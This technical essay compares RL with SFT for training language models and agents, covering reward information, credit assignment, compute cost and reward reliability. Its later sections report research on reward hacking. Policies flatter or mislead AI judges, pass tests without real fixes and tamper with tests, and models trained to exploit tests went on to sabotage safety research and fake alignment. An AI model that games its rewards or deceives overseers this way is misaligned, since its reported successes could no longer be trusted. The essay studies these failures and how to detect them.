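Ordinary RL gives every turn in an attempt the same score, even if a thirty-turn repair failed because of one bad edit, whereas SFT has a target for every token. RL raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on competition mathematics from 15.6% to 77.9%, though this comparison suggests it should learn very slowly. How much information a reward contains and what that information is about each explain part of this result.

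### Counting bits

If a model succeeds with probability $p$, finding out whether one attempt passed conveys on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.81 at 25%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.01 at one in a thousand. Suppose a model had to answer the divisibility question without any working and gave "400" a probability of 1%. Seeing the right answer would be worth $-\log_2 0.01$, or 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as the average pass-or-fail result. A worked solution contains more still. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), which John Schulman wrote with colleagues there, puts the usual loss on language-model datasets at about 1 bit per token, so a 300-token solution holds roughly 300 bits.

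This limit applies to any optimizer that uses policy gradients. The update is the gradient of the attempt's log-probability multiplied by the advantage. The model wrote the attempt itself, so only the advantage provides new information about what earns a reward. Thinking Machines show that the update can't convey more information about the reward than the advantage contains, which is zero bits if the model never succeeds, however long its attempts are. An algorithm that also learned to predict the environment's replies could get more information from each attempt.

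Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts is also subject to this limit. It has a target for every token, but the only outside information is which attempts passed. A teacher's demonstrations provide more. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. At one bit per token, the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used for distillation would hold about 800 million bits if they averaged just 1,000 tokens.

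### Thirteen parameters

These totals are theoretical upper limits, and nobody has measured how many bits a model absorbs in RL. But they lead to the testable prediction that RL should need very little room in the model's weights.

Thinking Machines tested how much one reward per attempt can teach by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which would supply 320,000 bits if every attempt supplied a full bit. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for their 8B model has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter should have had room for about 6 million bits. It learned as well as full fine-tuning did. In SFT, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

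In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further, using an adapter with only a handful of trainable numbers. Each number sets how much of a fixed, random pattern of changes to add to the model's weights. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
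|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each can hold 208 bits. The run included 90,000 attempts (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes), so even one bit per attempt would be far more than the model had to retain.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the few bits RL provides are more relevant to the task. Most of the 300 bits in a worked solution concern wording, such as whether to write "subtract" or "take away", and SFT doesn't distinguish the tokens that matter from those that don't. In RL, the signal from features that go with success adds up over many attempts, while the signal from irrelevant ones tends to cancel. This is the best reply to the bit-counting argument because it explains how RL can improve a model so quickly with so little information. *LoRA Without Regret* and the 13-parameter experiment are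 both consistent with this explanation, but neither tests it directly.

The experiment also has weaknesses as a comparison of RL with SFT. The SFT examples were not the model's own answers, so SFT had to teach an unfamiliar style as well as the mathematics. Some of RL's gain may have come from answer format, because the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K under a different test set-up. The results on harder problems are more convincing evidence that RL needs little capacity. Across six benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

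The number of bits a reward conveys is a poor guide to how much a score can improve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that choosing the best of eight trained models conveys at most three bits, even if the best one scores far higher than the rest. Three bits are enough because the eight models are already trained. RL on a pretrained model is similar when the model already has several ways of solving a problem and training only has to make it favor the right one.

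The few bits in each reward are an obstacle when the model has to learn something arbitrary. Suppose an agent must enter a six-digit department code that appears nowhere in its context. One demonstration supplies the whole code, which is about 20 bits. With RL, the agent would have to guess, and each wrong guess would rule out only one of a million codes.

### Why long attempts give noisy gradients

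The other difficulty is credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, gives 200 to 800 tokens as the typical length of a GSM8K answer. Attempts at SWE-bench repairs take 20 to more than 100 turns and at least 100,000 tokens, including the environment's output.

Take a 500-token answer and a thirty-turn repair in which the model writes 200 tokens per turn, or 6,000 in all. Let $S_t$ be the log-probability gradient of token $t$ with respect to one parameter, and $R$ the final reward. Jang expands the variance of the gradient estimate as

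$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(R\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t\Big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{Var}(RS_t)+2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(RS_i,RS_j)$$

There are $T$ variances but $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, about 125,000 for the answer and 18 million for the repair. If all the covariances are positive and of similar size, the variance grows with the square of the length.

That worst case doesn't arise with fresh samples and a single reward between 0 and 1. Given the text before it, each $S_t$ averages zero over the model's own choices, so the $S_t$ are uncorrelated with one another. It follows that

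$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(R\sum_t S_t\Big)\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t S_t\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}[S_t^2]$$

which grows only in proportion to $T$, as long as the individual terms don't get larger. Growth with the square of the length, or faster, remains possible if the attempts come from an older version of the model, or if rewards for separate steps add up to a total that grows with length.

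Even if the variance grows only linearly with length, the model has to write many more tokens. The repair is 12 times as long as the answer, so the variance could be 12 times as large. If the useful signal is no stronger, the trainer needs 12 times as many attempts for an equally reliable update. Each attempt is also 12 times as long, so the model has to write 144 times as many tokens.

But length alone can't explain why training agents is hard. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025, far more than the model writes in this repair, and one reward per answer worked well for mathematics. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, argue that the difficulty depends on the share of turns whose choices affect the outcome, which they call the decision density $\rho$. For example, once an agent has decided to look at the failing test, whether it runs that test or the whole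 suite barely changes its chance of fixing the bug. Such routine turns contribute nothing to the average gradient, but in any one attempt they still get the full advantage, which adds noise.

Pernot and Retault prove that if the number of decisive turns stays fixed while routine ones accumulate, a method that credits each turn perfectly improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the fraction of turns that are decisive. If only three of the thirty turns in the DeepChem repair matter, the improvement would be about 3.2 times as large as if all thirty did.

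Researchers tested this in a simulated maze of doors, where they could set the exact share of turns that were decisive. With one decisive turn in 51, turn-level credit gave 17 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a single score for the whole attempt, compared with 2.3 times when every turn was decisive. The saving in training steps was much smaller. The single-score method took about 2.1 times as many steps to reach the target when one turn in 51 was decisive, and about the same number when every turn was. The experiment used a small network and no language-model agents, and nobody has measured the share of decisive turns in real software repairs.

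### Giving each turn its own credit

Rewards during an attempt can reduce the noise and separate attempts that would all score zero at the end, but knowing what to reward is hard. A step in a calculation is often right or wrong on its own, while the value of a search depends on what it finds. Zhang distinguishes between bad decisions, sensible decisions made without some crucial information, and experiments that were worth trying even though they failed. If the trainer rewards the DeepChem agent for each new file it opens, the agent may learn to open files whether or not they help with the task.

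**Value models.** The trainer can use a value model, such as PPO's second network, to credit each turn with the change in the predicted chance of success, $V$:

$$\hat A_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

On the last turn, the actual reward replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. Suppose the prediction is 0.3 before the agent opens the right file and 0.6 afterwards. That turn gets +0.3, even if the repair later fails. A bad edit that then lowers the prediction from 0.6 to 0.4 gets −0.2. Over a run, the changes add up to the final reward minus the first prediction, so the method redistributes the outcome across turns without adding reward.

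GRPO in effect uses the group's average score as the prediction at every turn. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) argues that this works for single responses but becomes inaccurate in long tasks, where the chance of success can change a lot along the way. A learned value model could follow those changes, but *Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) notes that it is hard to train one accurately for such tasks. In Pernot and Retault's analysis, errors in the value model bring back the noise it was meant to remove. An error variance of $\sigma^2$ shrinks the benefit from $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ to $1/\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}$, which halves it when $\rho=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=0.3$.

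The results so far are mixed. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a failed run of a 7B search agent trained with a token-level value model. Errors and variance built up, and after step 250 the agent increasingly failed to follow the required output format. The paper's remedy was to correct for outdated samples one turn at a time and damp unreliable updates. Turn-PPO keeps the value model but treats each complete turn as one action, and Zhang reports that it was more stable than ordinary PPO on a shopping task and on Sokoban. Turns therefore seem to be a better unit than tokens for agents, but two small benchmarks are too little evidence to be sure.

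*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which needs no value model. GiGPO finds situations that several attempts at the same task share, then compares what happened after each attempt's next action. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, three attempts might reach the same countertop, and only the one that picks up the mug there might succeed.

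*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GiGPO with GRPO, HGPO (a variant that also takes earlier history into account), and its own method, ProGPO. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld.

| Method | 1.5B model | Larger run, validation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.8% | – |
| GiGPO | 85.5% | 93.0% |
| HGPO | 87.8% | 89.1% |
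| ProGPO | 90.1% | 94.5% |

Grouping situations clearly improved on GRPO, but the order of GiGPO and HGPO reversed in the larger run, so the ranking of the refinements isn't reliable.

The method also depends on recognizing when two situations are the same. In its main experiments, *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the environment's text to match exactly. Even an exact match can be misleading. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) describes two visits to one countertop where the agent was empty-handed both times, but on one visit it had already found and moved the target object. The problem would be worse in software repair, where two agents can get the same list of files when one has fixed the bug and the other has broken the code. Two agents in equivalent positions may also see slightly different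 text and never be matched.

A trainer can also have a program or another model score each turn. Zhang describes a design that checks turns automatically where it can, for example by running code, and uses an AI judge for the rest. This combination did better than either kind of score alone. TARL, which had a language model judge the turns of a tool-using agent, raised the pass rate on τ-bench by more than 6% over strong RL baselines. However, the November 2026 study of multi-turn RL found that even a strong language model judged actions unreliably.

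These methods are hard to compare because papers tend to use different models, tasks and budgets. Zhang checked 42 papers in detail and found that only 1 of 15 on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents repeated their training runs. A developer would do well to start with GRPO and add turn-level credit only if it beats GRPO alone in repeated runs on their task.

How the software weights long attempts is also worth checking. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) examines training that stores every turn as a separate example. In one of its pairs of ALFWorld attempts, one succeeds in 14 turns and the other fails after 50. The average score is 50% when counted by attempt but 22% when counted by turn, because the failure supplies most of the examples. This can be corrected without judging which turns mattered.

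### What the attempts cost

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Over 5.3 million attempts, that averages about 68 GPU-seconds per attempt, and each attempt's reward carries at most one bit of information. The paper also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

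Their own experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours and produced a formula for predicting the results of further training. With $R_0$ for the initial success rate, $A$ for the ceiling and $C$ for compute, the success rate is

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

At $C=C_{\text{mid}}$, the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B=1$, reaching 80% of the gain takes four times as much compute as reaching half, and reaching 90% takes nine times as much. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run on an 8B model, and the fitted curve closely predicted the second half.

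Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, while changing how the trainer normalized advantages made little difference. Some methods that led in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who runs a small pilot can pick the wrong method unless they fit the whole curve.

These predictions are for new problems of the kind used in training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of such curves varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem levels off, at a point that depends on the model, the dataset and the difficulty of the problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of compute to spend on RL rises with total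 compute, although it extrapolates from small models.

Training agents adds waiting time. Loading a new mathematics problem takes almost no time, but Zhang says resetting an environment can take from seconds to minutes. Suppose an iteration needs 3,000 software-repair runs, each sandbox takes a minute to prepare, and 300 can be prepared at once. Preparation alone adds ten minutes per iteration, or about 17 hours over 100 iterations.

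Developers can keep the graphics processors busy by generating new attempts while the model trains on earlier ones. Khatri and colleagues found that this reached about the same performance ceiling with less compute, because it cut idle time. It worked best when the trainer could get up to eight updates ahead of the model generating the attempts. Their tests covered mathematics and code without slow environments. An agent's run can take much longer than writing an answer, so it is more likely to be out of date by the time the trainer uses it.

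Even small agent experiments need many runs. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (HGPO, 2026) used 20,480 runs on a shopping task, with 128 environments in each of 160 iterations. Golubev and colleagues' software agent needed at least 100,000 runs.

### When demonstrations are the better buy

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open question when pass-or-fail rewards are enough and when a model needs richer supervision. A developer can still estimate which costs less for a particular task by measuring how often the model succeeds at it.

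If each attempt at a software repair costs $0.50 and GRPO makes eight attempts per task, each group of attempts costs $4. The model learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures.

| Success rate | Share of useful groups | Cost per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | $52 |
| 10% | 57% | $7 |
| 50% | 99% | $4 |

If the developer wants 10,000 useful groups, starting at a 10% success rate instead of 1% saves about $450,000. That would pay for 9,000 demonstrations at $50 each, and raising the success rate that much may take far fewer. Going from 10% to 50% saves only about another $30,000. The first demonstrations can therefore be an excellent investment even for a developer who intends to rely on RL, but later ones are worth buying only if they teach something RL wouldn't.

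The calculation somewhat overstates the savings, because a model that starts with a 1% success rate improves during RL and its later groups cost less. It also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. In practice, the developer could begin RL on the tasks where the model succeeds fairly often and buy demonstrations for the others.

Demonstrations are also better when the model lacks specific information, such as the commands of an unfamiliar tool, or when a cheap teacher already does the task well, as in the HotpotQA comparison. Slow environments strengthen the case for demonstrations because they can be reused. The case for RL is stronger when the model succeeds in a fair share of attempts and the available teachers are hardly better than the model.

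## When the reward can be trusted

The case for training on a model's own attempts instead of demonstrations assumes that a passing score means success. RL makes high-scoring attempts more likely whether or not they are good, so a faulty score can teach the model to exploit the fault, which researchers call reward hacking. SFT trains the model to copy the mistakes in its demonstrations, but it doesn't reward the model for finding new ones. A developer who can't score attempts reliably but has a few thousand good demonstrations may therefore do better with SFT, even on a task that would otherwise suit RL.

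Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic rewards in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that how often the score is wrong matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the error. If all eight attempts at a repair fail, but one scores 1 because of a fault in the tests, the model should learn nothing from the group. But GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone real success would get, and similar attempts become more common. The problem is worst on hard tasks because there are few real successes to compete with the false ones.

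### Learned judges

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so they let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for the truth. It labeled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then trained a policy against a small reward model and checked its responses with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score under RL followed

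$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the score is back where it started at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. On this formula, a policy that drifts to about 7.4 times the best KL divergence has lost everything it gained.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true scores and proposed a scaling law for reward models trained on limited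 preference data. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments.

More recent work has identified features that the judges wrongly reward. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, flattery or vagueness. The models' choices conflicted with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. AI judges chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about half the time. Some of the bias comes from human annotators. In the reward models' training data, they picked the response with lists or similar formatting 65.5% of the time when the other response had none. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that human raters also favor length and flattery, and warns that correcting one bias can push the policy towards another.

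Reward models can favor confident answers, which is a particular problem for a developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, most of them among the best available. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Several newer models had also overcorrected for the bias toward long answers, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

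A judge that reasons before scoring can still be misled by the policy it trains. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with AI judges, treating a 120-billion-parameter model's scores as the true ones. Every policy trained on judges that scored immediately ended up over-optimized, and using larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the "true" score rose too, but when the researchers read the responses, they saw that the policies had learned to write text that misled both the training judge and the 120-billion-parameter model. One 8B policy won about 90% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by another model. Agreement between two AI judges is therefore weak evidence of quality if nobody reads the responses.

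### Rubrics under pressure

A judge can misapply a rubric, and the rubric itself can be incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems on medical and science questions. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check whether the policy deserved credit for the rubric items it had just begun to earn credit for. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of these credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

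The rubrics were still incomplete even with the stronger judge. When AI judges used the rubrics to compare medical responses, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight went to things a response should contain, and under 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. A rubric for the tenant's question about suing could fail in the same way if it gave points for every legal topic mentioned and deducted none for an invented deadline. The evidence is limited because the judges were all AI models and each set-up had only one training run, but the results on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors, showed the same pattern.

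A model can train for hundreds of steps before it learns to exploit a bias in its reward, so a short pilot can miss the problem. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to an AI judge's score for a useless feature, such as praising one's own answer. A 4B model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, and the model that learned to praise its own answers scored 36.1.

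### Answer checkers

Rule-based checkers mostly make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, they almost never accept a wrong answer to a mathematics problem but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a checker that can't match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025) found that ordinary words mixed into the answer were the main cause of wrong rejections, while most of the errors in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) came from trivial details such as a final full stop or a line break. Developers can fix many of these errors before training by changing the checker's settings.

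To see what such errors do to RL, let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the difference that RL learns from is

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. Its $J$, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, was about 0.90. An AI checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ was 0.50. If the errors were random, the AI checker would preserve about half of the signal. When $J$ is zero, the reward carries no information, and when $J$ is negative, RL makes the model worse.

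Training can sometimes tolerate a lot of random error in the rewards. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the trainer reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, and in another study, reversing the rewards on just 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The Qwen result may also overstate this tolerance. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark when trained with random rewards, possibly because it had seen the problems in pretraining.

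A checker error is much more dangerous when the model can trigger it. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted correct answers but also any response containing the word "python". Accuracy on single attempts ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage depended on how much reward the trigger added and how often the model already produced it, so an error the model never triggers may do no harm.

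A checker can also be right about the answer and still reward bad reasoning. On a logic benchmark, models had to find a rule that explained a set of labels, but the checker tested only the labels. After RL, models often listed the labels one by one without finding a rule. In one case, this happened on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Proof checkers have a similar weakness. They confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but they don't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

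### Tests that pass without a repair

The tests for the DeepChem repair might check only that a ten-row dataset reports nine rows after losing one. A patch that returned 9 in that one case would pass and leave the library broken. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this is possible by having AI models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models saw the bug report, the tests and the beginning of the true fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the true fix on 22.4% of tasks, and the stronger Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%.

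Different behavior isn't always wrong behavior. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report described, the rates fell to 8.2% and 21.8%. They also show what a model can find when told to look, and ordinary training may find less. But the model does look harder as RL rewards it, and exploitation occurs without any such instruction. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, saw explicit cases in two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. (Tests err in the other direction too. An OpenAI audit that Rajan cites found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions.)

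Large training runs now include substantial repair work on the environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one run. Some popular environments had left the true fix in the repository's history, where an agent could read it. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi had a separate agent attack its environments, closed the gaps it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more. Such work can reduce exploitation without making tasks harder. In one audit of agent graders, it cut the exploitation rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the success rate unchanged.

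### When exploitation spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit tests in vulnerable coding environments also began to misbehave outside coding. The models reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable mitigation was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to exploit them, but this no longer led to misbehavior elsewhere.

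Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with a 70B Llama model and 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Models trained with the inoculation prompt misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to exploit the tests. Another replication found no measurable benefit from the prompt, so it isn't a dependable safeguard yet. Before RL, Jose and Stastny also trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described exploitation as harmless. The model endorsed that view when asked, but after RL it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Their prompts hinted at the available exploits, which makes exploitation more likely than in normal training. Repairing the tests is still the better first step, since it prevents both the bad code and any misbehavior that might follow from it.

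### What demonstrations get wrong

SFT avoids a faulty reward only if the demonstrations didn't depend on one. If the demonstrations are runs that passed tests, some will still contain wrong fixes. Rajan examined 873 such runs from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the fixes wrong. In a second public training set, the figure was 5.4%. No person checked these labels, and a second AI reviewer put the share in the first set at about 10%.

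Even a much smaller share can matter if RL comes later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic task in which a model could either solve the problem or tamper with its test. When they ran RL directly on eight models, only two learned to tamper. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 passing runs from a stronger model, 1.2% of which passed by cheating. Tampering was still close to zero after SFT, but during RL it rose to between 80% and 90% of attempts in two of the models. Llama-3.1-8B resisted throughout. SFT had introduced a habit that rarely appeared until RL rewarded it, so both stages contributed.

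Correct demonstrations can also teach bad habits, as the loss of safety after SFT on long mathematics solutions showed. And checking a response by running it, even in an imperfect environment, may still be more reliable than reading it. Running the DeepChem script shows whether the library reports nine rows, whereas a person or model reading the patch has to infer it. Rajan examined an AI judge's assessments of whether new tests would block known exploits. Of the positive verdicts that could be checked by execution, 38% were wrong, even after Rajan had removed tests that rejected the true fix. RL on good tests can therefore be safer than SFT on examples that have been checked only by reading.

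### Checks before training

A developer can learn a lot about a reward from a few hundred scored responses, before paying for any RL:

1. **Do experts agree?** If experts who grade the same responses often disagree, the task needs a clearer definition of success before it needs a judge. Where they do agree, their grades show how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. The responses should come from the model that will be trained, because a judge may do worse on its output than on a standard test set.
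2. **What does a lazy solution score?** The developer should submit an empty reply, a patch that changes nothing, a confident answer with no content, and a flattering one. Gupta and Joshi describe AI judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. In another experiment, RL against a simple pass-or-fail judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model had learned to submit nothing.
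3. **What can an attacker find?** Random samples easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1% of responses, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. A strong model told to look for exploits will find more, and it should be at least as capable as the trained model is likely to become. Any test added as a repair must accept the true solution. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote for this purpose did not.
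4. **What will measure success independently?** The developer needs a measure that never enters the reward, such as hidden tests, expert grades or a judge from another model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is more generous, but a growing gap suggests exploitation. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward gave no reason to stop. People should also read some of the highest-scoring responses.
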